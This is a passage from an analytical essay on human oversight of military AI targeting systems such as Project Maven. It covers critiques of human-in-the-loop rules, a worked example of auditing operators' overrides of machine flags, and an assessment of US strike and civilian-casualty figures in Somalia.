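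Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the system.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) proposes that overseers need enough power to affect the outcome, enough information about the system, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. The reviewers at Kenwood appear to have had all four, and they caught the error. An officer who has 20 seconds per name and can check only whether the target is a man lacks at least the necessary information.

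Another reply is that armed forces may use a flawed system whether or not a rule requires a human operator, so removing the operator would remove the last chance to stop some mistakes. Green could answer that the promise of human control helps persuade politicians and the public to accept the system. The rule has made matters worse if they would have rejected the system without that promise, but if the military would have bought it anyway, even an unreliable operator may be better than none. The answer probably varies from system to system.

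Green's objection is strongest against a rule that requires someone to approve each flag without ensuring they have the time or evidence to judge it. It is weaker where an operator can get information by radio that the machine cannot. Green studied civilian government policies, and a court reviewing a risk score usually has more time than a missile crew. But his demand for evidence applies equally to weapons, because a commander can test whether operators catch wrong flags before relying on them to do so.

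### Measuring whether operators rely on the machine well

Organisations often report how many flags operators override, but that figure does not show whether the overrides improve decisions. Suppose an auditor reviews 200 flags and finds that 160 were right and 40 were wrong. The operator overrode 10 of the right flags and 10 of the wrong ones. The operator therefore made 160 correct decisions, by following 150 right flags and rejecting 10 wrong ones. That is 80 per cent, the same as if the operator had followed every flag, although an override rate of 10 per cent may look like careful scrutiny.

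The same override rate could come from operators of very different quality. In this table, a wrongful engagement counts as three misses:

| Who decides | Right flags overridden | Wrong flags overridden | Correct decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 80% | 120 |
| Operator who overrides at random | 16 | 4 | 74% | 124 |
| Audited operator | 10 | 10 | 80% | 100 |
| Operator who overrides only wrong flags | 0 | 20 | 90% | 60 |

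All three operators override 20 flags. The audited operator is no more accurate than the machine but still reduces the loss from 120 to 100, because preventing ten wrongful engagements is worth more than stopping ten extra attackers. If the two errors were equally bad, that operator would not reduce the loss.

Auditors should therefore report the override rate for wrong flags separately from the rate for right ones. Here the operator rejected 25 per cent of wrong flags and about 6 per cent of right ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. But with only 40 wrong flags, the operator's long-run rate of catching them could plausibly be from about 14 to 40 per cent. Auditors should also separate the results for quiet days from those for raids, since an operator who does well in one may do badly in the other.

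The audit needs a fair sample. If investigators look only at strikes that led to complaints, they will find many wrong flags that operators followed and hardly any correct flags that operators rejected. They also need to review some objects that the machine never flagged, to find threats it missed. The truth can be especially hard to establish after an override, because if the operator decided not to strike, there is no wreckage to examine. Test flags with known answers can supply some of the missing data, provided operators do not recognise them as tests.

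A commander can use the same audit to compare arrangements. For instance, officers on half the shifts could commit to a judgment before they see the machine's advice. If those officers reject more wrong flags without rejecting many more right ones, the extra time may be worth it. The West Point results show why both rates matter, because a raw count of people who did not switch made aversion look far more common than it probably was.

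### What the Somalia figures can show

Better decisions should eventually mean less harm for the same military result, so outcome data could also help test whether decisions have improved. In the main example, Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017 and found that both strikes and civilian deaths rose sharply.

Most of the rise in deaths came from there being more strikes. There were about 2.4 times as many strikes, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. If Maven helped US forces find more targets, it could have contributed to the increase in strikes even if each flag was as accurate as the judgment it replaced. An audit of individual flags would not reveal harm caused by the additional strikes.

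The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to just over 30 of 153, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that the typical strike became more dangerous to civilians, even before considering the cause.

Several other changes at about the same time could each have increased civilian deaths without AI. Earlier in 2017, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The surge in strikes had also begun that spring, months before Maven arrived.

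The number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Airwars counts far more. The official figure is too small to compare the two periods, so the Airwars count is more useful here, but it depends on what people in dangerous areas are able to report. If reporting improved after 2017, that would account for part of the increase.

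Maven's early accuracy gives some reason for concern. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. But developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so Somalia was not new terrain for it. Asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no supporting figures.

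Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. To find out whether Maven increased harm, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, and count how many real targets each group hit.

This information has become public for at least one set of strikes. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command disclosed that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, which according to Airwars was the first such statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. This links his death to strikes in which Maven was used, but linking it to a wrong flag would require the record of what Maven flagged, what the operators checked and why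 they approved the target.
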